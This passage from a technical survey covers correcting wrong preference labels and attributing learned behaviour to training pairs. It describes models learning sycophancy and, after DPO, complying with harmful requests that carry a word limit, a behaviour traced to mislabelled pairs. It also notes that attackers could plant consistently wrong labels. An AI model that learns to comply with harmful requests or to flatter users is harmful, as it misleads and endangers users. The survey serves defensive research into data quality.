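| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving out expensive labels, and text similarity adds only 0.01 to 0.03. The effect on a trained policy was smaller. After GRPO training with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 74.5 percent of the attacks in HarmBench, a safety test, up from 72.7 percent without correction. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, which an attacker could create.

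### Dropping pairs that the policy has outgrown

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that uses a model's judgment to discard pairs whose labels may be correct. It addresses a problem with DPO, which makes the chosen response more likely even if it is only the better of two poor answers. Before each pass through the data, the policy writes a new response to every prompt, and a reward model scores both that response and the chosen one. If the new response scores higher, the method permanently removes the pair.

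In the main experiment, the same large reward model assigned the labels and scored the results, so the labels contained no errors by the test's standard. The chosen response was the best of 16 in half of the pairs and the better of two in the rest. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with filtering on this mixture did about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on best-of-16 pairs alone. The filtered runs could make up to twice as many passes through the data, so filtering was not the only difference from ordinary DPO on the mixture.

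A second experiment mixed original responses from Anthropic's dataset with responses written by a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. On helpfulness, it preferred the trained model's answers 62.8 percent of the time with filtering and 54.3 percent without. On harmlessness, the figures were 94.4 and 89.1 percent.

The filter ignores the rejected response, although a pair with a mediocre chosen response can still teach the policy to avoid a dangerous rejected one. It also depends on a single new response per prompt. Morimura and colleagues found that requiring the new response to win by a larger margin generally lowered performance.

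### The probability that a label is right

Deleting a suspect pair discards whatever it could still teach. Before choosing an alternative, it helps to know how suspect the label is. Suppose that a fraction ε of labels flip at random after the annotator has chosen, and that the current model gives the recorded choice a margin of Δ. The label is either an intact record of that choice, with probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or a flipped record of the opposite choice, with probability εσ(−Δ). The probability that the label is right is therefore

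(1 − ε)σ(Δ) / [(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)].

With ε = 0.2 and Δ = −2, the first term is 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095 and the second is 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.176. The probability is 0.095 / 0.271, or 0.35, so the label is more likely reversed than right. The same margin means something different in a cleaner dataset:

| Margin of the recorded choice | Probability right, ε = 0.05 | Probability right, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
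| 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| −2 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| −3 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| −4 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

A label is more likely to be wrong than right when its margin is below −log[(1 − ε)/ε], where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. This threshold is −1.39 when 20% of labels are wrong and −2.94 when 5% are. In a dataset with 5% wrong labels, a filter that removes every pair with a margin below −2 would also remove the pairs between −2.94 and −2, most of which are labeled correctly.

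In this calculation, "right" only means that the label matches what the annotator chose. The 35 percent are annotators who really preferred the less popular response. The formula also assumes that the model's margin is accurate, so when the model is overconfident, honest disagreement looks like error.

### Losses that allow for errors

If developers know the error rate, they can keep every pair and change the loss instead. Write L(given) for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and L(reversed) for the loss on its opposite. The corrected loss is

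[(1 − ε)L(given) − εL(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

If ε = 0.2 and an annotator chose response A over response B, the label favours A 80 percent of the time, which gives a loss of (0.8L_A − 0.2L_B)/0.6. The other 20 percent of the time it favours B, which gives a loss of (0.8L_B − 0.2L_A)/0.6. In the weighted average the L_B terms cancel and leave L_A, so the average loss is the same as with clean labels.

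Applied to DPO, this loss is called rDPO. A simpler alternative, cDPO, minimises (1 − ε)L(given) + εL(reversed), which keeps the model from becoming more than 1 − ε sure of any label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, build the possibility of a flip into the predicted probability itself and minimise

−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)].

These losses treat a suspicious label very differently. The table shows how strongly each one pulls the margin toward the recorded label when ε is 0.2:

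| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Loss of Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

The corrected loss produces larger gradients than plain DPO, even on the labels that are most likely wrong. It does not identify errors, and works only because correct labels on similar pairs also produce larger gradients, which outweigh those from the wrong labels. That requires many similar pairs. If a large model can fit one pair in isolation, the size of the gradient on that pair's margin never drops below 0.33, and the margin keeps growing for as long as training continues.

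Xu and colleagues' loss function has almost no gradient at a margin of −4, so a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction has little effect on training. This limits the damage from wrong labels but also makes it harder for correct labels to fix the model's mistakes.

### Estimating the error rate for each label

The losses in the table use a single error rate, but people make more mistakes on long or confusing responses. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate error rate ε for each pair. A logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the policy and the policy's implied rewards. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. If the estimate for a pair rises above 0.5, the policy learns the reversed label.

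Xu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback by flipping preference labels depending on such features. At a flip rate of 40 percent, Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO picked the better response in 65.0 percent of test pairs, compared with 78.9 percent for their method. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 62.1 and 78.5 percent. rDPO, which assumes the same flip rate for all pairs, did no better than DPO on Llama, at 64.0 percent.

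The test suited the method well. Xu and colleagues used a logistic rule to choose which labels to flip, then used a logistic regression to recover that rule, although they made this harder by giving the regression only the length features. Before adding the flips, they also removed pairs with similar quality scores, on which a correct label is easiest to mistake for an error. This left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. With no added flips, a Pythia-1B model trained with their method beat its starting point 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for DPO.

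Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate their error rates. For example, 60 percent of labels could favour agreeing with the user because 60 percent of annotators prefer agreement, or because 45 percent do and one-sided errors account for the rest. CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, resolves this with a small set of trusted labels, for example from experts. In their experiments, the trusted set was 5 percent of the training data, which would mean 5,000 expert judgments for a dataset of 100,000.

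Like SelectiveRM, CleanRM works with good-or-bad labels on single responses. One network estimates the error rates μ (good recorded as bad) and ν (bad recorded as good) for each response. The method uses them to undo the errors on average, replacing each label r with

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

If both rates are 0.2, a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33. Neither number makes sense as an individual preference, but their average over many labels recovers the true share of good responses. Optimal transport then measures how far the repaired labels are from the trusted labels on similar texts, and training adjusts the error rates to shrink that distance. Finally, a reward model trains on all the noisy labels with a corrected loss. For a response labelled "good", it is

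[(1 − ν)L(good) − μL(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν),

which reduces to the earlier formula when μ and ν are equal.

Pan and colleagues used the same three datasets as for SelectiveRM, but let the predictions of a reward model determine how likely each label was to flip. An R² below zero means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
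|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM, no trusted labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, with trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Trusted labels did not guarantee much of an advantage, as TrainRef, the strongest competitor that used them, barely beat SelectiveRM, which did not. CleanRM gained more from estimating separate error rates, although some other methods had a lower average absolute error. Qwen3-8B trained with CleanRM's reward model gave safe answers to 79.4 percent of HarmBench attacks, compared with 72.7 percent with SelectiveRM and 66.5 percent with no correction.

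The trusted labels in this experiment were original labels that Pan and colleagues had not flipped. In practice, experts may disagree with ordinary annotators about what makes a good answer. CleanRM would then treat that disagreement as error and shift the reward toward the experts' taste, which the developers may not want.

### Keep, reverse or treat as a tie

Some pairs have no right label because the two responses are about equally good, so reversing the label is as arbitrary as keeping it. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore adds a third option, which treats neither response as preferred.

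PLC-DPO starts with a short period of ordinary DPO, since the policy's margins mean little at first. It then standardises each pair's margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high standardised margin z favours keeping the label, a low one favours reversing it, and a value near zero favours a tie. A softmax function turns the three scores into weights that add up to one, and these weights mix three losses:

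- keep: −log σ(Δ)
- reverse: −log σ(−Δ)
- tie: log(1 + e^|Δ|), which is smallest when the margin is zero

When no option clearly leads, the method falls back on ordinary DPO. The method reuses probabilities that DPO already computes, so it adds almost no running time.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with DPO trained on the same data across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. With a reward model as the judge, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO averaged 60.5 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B on the Nectar dataset, the win rate was 50.0 percent with the original labels, 56.5 percent after 20 percent of the labels were randomly flipped, and 72.3 percent after 30 percent were flipped. RE-PO, an earlier method that weights the recorded and reversed directions of each pair by their estimated probabilities, performed about the same as DPO, with an average win rate of 49.2 percent across the 57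 combinations.

ROPO, which combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering, is an example of a method that can do poorly on good data. It won 69.3 percent of comparisons on Nectar when 30 percent of the labels were flipped, but only 25.9 percent with the original labels. The experiment does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the loss.

The option to reverse labels accounts for most of PLC-DPO's gain. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing this option lowered the average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0 to 51.6 percent, while removing the tie option lowered it only to 57.6 percent. The tie option's weight also rises only slightly for real ties. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgments per pair, the weight averaged 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.100 when most of them called the pair a tie.

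### When the judge shares the mistake

A model that learns from biased labels will flag the labels that contradict the bias. For example, if 60 percent of labels favour agreeing with a mistaken user and 40 percent favour correcting the user, on comparisons that are otherwise alike, the reward model learns to favour agreement, and the labels for correction have the higher loss. If developers drop the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss, all the dropped pairs favour correction. Agreement then leads by 60 to 20, or 3 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies its odds of agreeing by about 59,000, compared with 58 before the filter. More models trained on the same labels would also favour agreement. Only outside information can expose the bias, such as trusted labels from people who do not share it.

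Hard comparisons cause a similar problem without any bias in the labels. Cho and colleagues measured whether PLC-DPO gave more reversal weight to labels they had flipped than to those they had left alone. The detection score is the chance that a random flipped pair gets more of this weight than a random unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.50:

| Labels flipped | Average reversal weight, flipped | Average reversal weight, unflipped | Detection score |
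|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, at random | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 5%, hard pairs | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 10%, hard pairs | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 20%, hard pairs | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 30%, hard pairs | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

With 5 percent of labels flipped on hard pairs, detection was much worse than guessing, and reversing the label was the leading option for 26 percent of all pairs. This is probably because the model already favored the wrong response on many hard pairs. Flipping a correct label on one of those pairs makes it agree with the model, while the correct labels on other hard pairs still look wrong.

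Even for random flips, where the score was 0.73, most of the reversal weight went to labels that had not been flipped. These made up four-fifths of the labels and had an average weight of 0.20, which gave them about 62 percent of the total. Some of them may have been wrong in the original data, but probably not most. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights are training signals and do not establish which labels are wrong.

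PLC-DPO nevertheless beat DPO on UltraFeedback when no labels had been deliberately flipped, winning 60.7 percent of comparisons. Reversing some correct labels also keeps the policy from becoming overconfident, which may help by itself, so a higher win rate doesn't prove that a method found wrong labels.

Another limitation of artificial flips is that they treat the original labels as correct, so a method gets no credit for finding a real mistake and may lose points for it. Cho and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing PLC-DPO's reversal weights with a separate reward model's judgments on 8,000 unaltered pairs. The reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the labels, and the weights predicted these disagreements with a score of 0.78. But no person rechecked the disputed labels, so the two models could both be wrong where they agree.

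The test closest to ordinary use was training on the original HH-RLHF labels, where PLC-DPO with Qwen2.5-7B won 56.5 percent of comparisons against DPO. All the methods eventually made the policy worse on this dataset because its older responses were poorer than what the model could already write. The policy took longer to get worse with PLC-DPO, but part of this advantage may have come from learning less from poor responses, whether or not their labels were correct.

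## Estimating the effect of a single preference pair

A model's disagreement with a label suggests that the label may be wrong, but it does not measure how much the pair harms training. Influence scores estimate that harm by predicting how a target metric would change if developers left the pair out of training. The target is usually the average loss on a reference set, a small collection of pairs that represents the intended objective.

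The exact method is to train twice, once with the pair and once without it, and subtract:

score = target loss without the pair − target loss with the pair.

A harmful pair has a negative score. Scoring every pair in a dataset of 50,000 by retraining without it takes 50,001 training runs, including one on the full dataset. Developers can avoid the extra runs either by tracking how each pair changed the model during a single run or by estimating the model that retraining without the pair would have produced.

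### Tracing the training steps

A gradient lists how quickly a loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases. Training on a pair moves the parameters a small distance against that pair's gradient, g_pair. The distance is set by the learning rate η, so the parameters change by −η g_pair. For a small step, the change in the target loss is approximately the dot product of its own gradient, g_target, with this movement. The target loss therefore falls by

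η (g_target · g_pair).

Take a model with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and a target gradient of (2, 1). A pair with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product with the target gradient of 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so training on it lowers the target loss by 0.3. A pair with gradient (−1, 0.5) has a dot product of −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so it raises the target loss by 0.15 and is harmful.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that adds up these effects over every step that used the sample. When a step uses a batch of samples, TracIn assigns each sample its share of the batch's effect. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

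Replaying every step of a long run is impractical, so the usual version of TracIn computes the dot products only at a few checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this shortcut can make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. Garima and colleagues found that an early checkpoint of an image classifier exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one exposed more mislabelled trucks. Checkpoints from the end of training add little because the gradients are tiny by then.

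The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one sample at a time, without momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which uses momentum and rescales the step for each parameter, so a pair's real effect can differ from the dot product's estimate.

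### Estimating the result of retraining

Influence functions estimate where the parameters would end up if training ran again without the pair. Suppose training has reached the minimum of the average loss over N pairs. The gradients of all the pairs then cancel out. Removing one pair upsets this balance by g_pair/N, and the parameters move until the remaining gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the training loss, which the Hessian matrix H records. Where the loss curves sharply, a small movement is enough to restore the balance. The parameters shift by approximately H⁻¹g_pair/N, which changes the target loss by

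(1/N) g_target · H⁻¹g_pair.

Accounting for curvature can change whether a pair is classed as harmful or helpful. In the two-parameter example, suppose the training loss has a curvature of 8 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. For the pair with gradient (−1, 0.5), multiplying by H⁻¹ gives (−0.125, 0.5). The dot product with (2, 1) is now −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, so the pair that looked harmful is slightly helpful. Its harmful effect comes through the first parameter, but the other pairs constrain that parameter so strongly that leaving this one out would barely change it.

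The formula requires training to have converged, which Garima and colleagues note is rarely true of modern networks. The Hessian is also enormous, even when developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. With 42 million such weights, the Hessian has about 1.8 quadrillion entries. Practical methods either approximate its inverse or ignore curvature and use the plain dot product.

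The two approaches also treat duplicates differently. If a dataset contains two copies of a harmful pair, leaving one out may change the model little because the other still has the same effect. TracIn scores each copy by the harm it did during training.

### What the score measures in a preference pair

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, adapted influence functions to reward model training and DPO, to study why training on HH-RLHF had made models less truthful and more inclined to agree with stereotypes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, write out the score for DPO. Without the Hessian, it is proportional to

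(1 − σ(Δ)) (d_target · d_pair).

Here d_pair is the parameter direction that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and d_target is a weighted average of such directions over the reference set. The first factor is the usual DPO weight at the policy's implied margin Δ.

Reversing a label flips the sign of d_pair and changes the weight. If the implied margin is 2 and the dot product is 1, the correctly labelled pair scores 0.12 and the reversed pair scores −0.88. A pair unrelated to the target scores close to zero even if its label is very surprising, but a filter based on loss alone would still flag it.

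### Detecting planted length and sycophancy bias

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* tested whether the scores can find labels biased toward longer or more sycophantic responses. For each bias, the study took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped some labels in that direction. It then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and scored every pair against a reference set selected to oppose the bias. The chosen response was always the shorter one in the length set and the less sycophantic one in the sycophancy set.

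| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Pairs in the reference set | 2,629 | 171 |
| Detection score, influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Detection score, reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Unflipped labels flagged when catching 80% of flipped ones | 34% | 51% |

A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking pairs by the reward model's confidence is a form of the disagreement filter, and it did much worse here, probably because the reward model had learned the bias. Even with influence scores, a filter that catches 80 percent of the length-biased labels would flag about 5,500 pairs, of which only about one in seven would have a flipped label.

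Some of the other flagged labels were probably wrong in the original data. People checked the 100 pairs in the unaltered dataset that were scored as most harmful against the reference set of short answers, and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. Among 100 random pairs, they judged 13 mislabelled. The scores therefore help find real mistakes, but automatically reversing all 100 suspect labels would have made almost as many correct labels wrong as it fixed.

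The experiment also shows how a filter can overfit to its reference set. The study reversed the labels of the most harmful 9.84 percent of pairs, half as many again as it had flipped, and retrained the reward model:

| Training labels | Accuracy when the shorter response is better | Accuracy when the longer response is better |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| After reversing the most harmful labels | 64.1% | 38.1% |
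| Original labels, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% |

The corrected model did better on short answers than the model trained on the original labels, but worse on long ones. The pairs in the first accuracy column were also the reference set, so part of the improvement may be specific to those pairs. Averaged over all test pairs, accuracy rose only from about 47 to 49 percent. That is no better than guessing, so these results are little evidence of how much the correction would help a good reward model.

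A reference set can be small, but it has to resemble the training data. As few as 50 pairs were enough to detect the planted bias accurately. When the reference pairs came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the detection score fell to 0.620.

### Removing the worst tenth

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested whether removing harmful pairs improves a reward model. They used about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. To save computation, they gave the model the summaries without the source texts. They scored every training pair against 100 reference pairs with an approximate inverse Hessian, removed the most harmful training pairs and retrained from the same starting point.

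Removing 10 percent of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5 percent, the best result at any level of pruning. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that this gain over training on all the data was not statistically significant. The test set had 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Pruning 15 percent left accuracy about the same or very slightly higher.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tried the plain dot product, which ignores curvature. Removing the pairs it rated most harmful worked about as well as removing random pairs. It was better than the full influence score at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30 percent it rated most helpful reduced the reward model to chance accuracy, compared with about 56 percent accuracy when the full score was used. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for harmful pairs. But the two methods rated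 largely the same pairs as most harmful, so removing those pairs should have had similar effects, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

A gain this small can still justify the method, partly because average accuracy can hide an important improvement. If a bias affects 2 percent of test pairs, correcting it completely raises accuracy by at most 2 points, but policy training could amplify that bias into a common behaviour. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did not train a policy, so their experiment does not show whether this would happen.

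The second is that the scores save people's time even if nobody deletes a pair automatically. In HH-RLHF, 47 mistakes turned up among the 100 highest-ranked pairs. At the error rate in the random sample, reviewers would have to read about 360 pairs to find that many. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* reports processing 100,000 pairs in about 11 hours by compressing each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Once the compressed gradients exist, scoring all the pairs takes about 90 seconds, so developers can try several reference sets and see whether the same pairs keep ranking high.

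### When the best scores mislead

Zhang and colleagues found that the pairs with the highest influence scores did not make the best training data, which suggests that the scores are unreliable. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and scored each pair by the plain dot product against 3,000 reference pairs. They then split the training pairs into three equal groups by score, continued training on each group separately and tested the resulting models on 300 other pairs.

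Training on the lowest-scoring third made the test loss rise, as expected. With the middle third, the test loss fell steadily. With the highest-scoring third, it fell at first and then rose, even though the average test margin kept growing.

Loss and average margin can rise together when a few pairs improve a lot and many get slightly worse. Suppose four test pairs each have a margin of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.47. If one margin grows to 6 and the other three fall to −0.5, the average margin rises to 1.1, but the average loss also rises, to 0.73. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring pairs make the model overfit to a narrow set of preferences. They argue that the reference labels are imperfect, so an extreme match with them doesn't guarantee quality. The scores also predict the effect of one small step, and repeated training on the same pairs moves the model much further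 than that.

Their remedy, the truncated influence function, keeps only pairs with scores in the middle range. Computing the scores for 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so they also developed a faster substitute called LossDiff-IRM. It combines two measurements:

- LossDiff is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy that has trained further on the reference set.
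- IRM, the implicit reward margin, is the policy's implied margin Δ for the pair.

LossDiff works because the dot product is symmetric. In the earlier example, a training step on the pair with gradient (1, 1) lowered the target loss by 0.3. A step of the same size on the target also lowers that pair's loss by 0.3. Developers can therefore train one copy of the model on the reference set and compare losses, without computing a gradient for every pair. LossDiff-IRM keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range on both measurements. Scoring the 5,000 pairs this way took five minutes, excluding the time to train the copy.

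In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied LossDiff-IRM to 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs, with another 12,227 as the reference set. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the DPO-trained model to its starting point on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts:

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% with the highest margins from a separate reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
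| 64% selected by LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Adding the reference pairs to ordinary DPO training did not help, so the extra data does not explain the gain. But a separate reward model, which needs no reference set, achieved more than half of the improvement on both models.

The method also worked with a noisy reference set. After Zhang and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the reference labels at random, Llama still won 80.4 percent of comparisons. Random flips tend to shorten d_target without reversing its direction, just as they shrink a reward margin without changing its sign. The experiment could not test the effect of a consistent bias, because the training and reference pairs came from the same dataset with the same GPT-4 ratings.

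### A pair that helps one model can harm another

An influence score depends on the model as well as the pair. For example, a pair that favours a longer explanation may improve a model that answers too briefly and harm one whose answers are already too long. Zhang and colleagues found that LossDiff-IRM selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap between models from the same family, and concluded that a pair can benefit one model and harm another.

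This evidence is indirect because it does not come from retraining two models with and without the same pair. Errors in the scores could also explain some of the differences. Still, the formula gives a clear reason to expect such cases, because both the margin and the gradients change from model to model. They also change during training, so a list of harmful pairs can go out of date even for the model that produced it.

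### Why the effects do not add up

Developers rarely remove just one pair. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, but this can be badly wrong when the pairs resemble each other. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the target loss is θ², and θ is currently 1. The dataset contains ten near-identical harmful pairs, and removing any one of them lowers θ by 0.2. The gradient of the target loss is 2, so each pair's score predicts that removing it will lower the loss by 0.4:

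| Pairs removed | Predicted fall in target loss | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Removing five pairs brings θ to zero, the best possible value. Removing all ten takes it to −1, where the loss is as high as it was at the start, even though each pair was harmful when judged alone. The reward model that became worse at recognising good long answers may have overshot in a similar way.

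Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the summed scores often rank groups well on real datasets even when the predicted effect sizes are far off, but showed that this does not always hold. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the sum with a term for every two samples in the group, based on how similarly they affect the target. In the example above, the correction is 0.04 times the square of the number of pairs removed, which is the whole gap between the predicted and actual values.

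Ignoring these interactions can make selection worse than choosing examples at random. Heo and colleagues chose 5 percent of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples to train Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random examples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results were 19.4 for the highest-scoring examples and 46.8 for random ones. When the method chose one example at a time and penalised similarity to those already chosen, the average rose to 66.9.

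These were ordinary training examples, not preference pairs, and picking the best 5 percent is a harder test than removing the worst 10 percent. Still, developers can take the same precaution when filtering by removing a small group of harmful pairs, retraining, and computing new scores before removing more.

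## Tracing a learned behaviour back to preference pairs

Developers choose the target for influence scores in advance. But the search for the responsible feedback often starts after training, when a model shows an unwanted behaviour and someone has to find what caused it.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" to a reward used in training. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent, and rose further with later models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. OpenAI then compared rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts for the same task that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to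 the rollouts that mentioned these creatures. The company removed that reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words.

Searching for a word is easy, but even then most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. A behaviour such as complying with harmful requests can appear in any wording, so finding the pairs a model learned it from requires comparing what the responses do.

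### Matching activations

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Xiao and Aranguri compare activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text.

Their method needs a copy of the model from before DPO and one from after. Both copies answer the same prompt, and the earlier copy then processes both answers. Averaging its activations over each answer gives two lists of numbers, and the difference between them is a vector that represents the change in behaviour:

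b = a(answer after DPO) − a(answer before DPO).

The earlier copy also processes both responses in every preference pair, which gives a vector for each pair:

d = a(chosen) − a(rejected).

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

(b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose that b is (3, −1) in a model with only two activations. A pair with d = (4, 1) scores 0.84, and the same pair with its label reversed scores −0.84. A pair with d = (1, 3) scores zero.

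DPO trains the model to favour the chosen response, so a high-scoring pair should push the model toward the new behaviour. The score doesn't include how strongly DPO weights the pair. This omission matters little at first, because all pairs start with the same weight, but the weights diverge during training.

### A word limit that unlocks harmful answers

Xiao and Aranguri tested the method on OLMo 2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its preference data and intermediate copies of its models. When they asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused both before and after DPO. When they added "(no more than 50 words)", the DPO model complied 95 percent of the time, while the pre-DPO model still refused every time.

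The pattern also appeared with other requests. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 harmful requests with a similar formatting instruction from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, and sampled 100 answers to each. The share of harmful answers rose sharply after DPO, but only when the formatting instruction was present. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

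To represent the behaviour, they had Grok 4 write 8,000 other harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful answers only from the DPO model and only with the added instruction. They averaged the 150 behaviour vectors to get the probe, the single direction against which they scored every pair. As a check, they added the probe to the earlier model's activations as it answered. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly any more of those without one, so the probe captured something more specific than a general willingness to do harm.

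The highest-scoring pairs contained harmful requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response refused, so the dataset rewarded both compliance and refusal. Which pairs count as mistakes depends partly on the developer's policy. One of the top five pairs rewards a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance, and one of the bottom five rewards a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, but some developers would want a model to write both the poem and the critique.

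These labels were assigned automatically. GPT-4o graded answers from several models against a rubric. The answer with the highest grade became the chosen response, and one of the others was picked at random as the rejected response. An answer that follows every formatting instruction may earn a high grade even when the request is harmful, which would explain why so many doubtful labels favour compliance.

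### Removing pairs, reversing labels and dropping sources

Xiao and Aranguri then edited the dataset of 378,000 pairs, repeated DPO from the same starting point and measured harmful answers to the 120 requests:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Reverse the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests, slightly lower GSM8K score |
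| Drop all pairs with a response from four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change on GSM8K |

Removing the 30,000 pairs, about 8 percent of the data, had no noticeable effect on GSM8K or on a test of instruction following. Xiao and Aranguri take the stronger effect of reversing labels as a sign that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs. But reversal would probably have a stronger effect even if the labels were correct, because it adds a push toward refusal, while removing a pair only ends its push toward compliance.

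For the last row of the table, they counted how many of each source model's chosen responses were among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs and dropped the four models with the largest shares. These four models differed between scoring methods. The most effective choice came from scoring each pair by its best match with any one of the 150 behaviour vectors instead of their average. If the 20 models had written equally many responses, dropping four would remove about 37 percent of the pairs, so the 84 percent figure comes from removing much more of the data than the other two.

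Xiao and Aranguri also compared the probe with two other methods for ranking pairs. One was LESS, a gradient-based influence method that they adapted to DPO. The other used GPT-5-mini to rate the toxicity of both responses in each pair and ranked the pairs by the difference. When they removed 30,000 pairs, the probe's ranking reduced harmful answers the most. At the smallest removal they tested, both other methods did better, so the probe has no clear advantage for a developer who wants to delete as little as possible.

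Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 requests, which required generating 400 answers to each of 8,000 requests and scoring all 3.2 million with GPT-5-mini. LESS also has this extra cost because it used the same 150 requests, but ranking by toxicity does not need them.

### Persona vectors and Concept Influence

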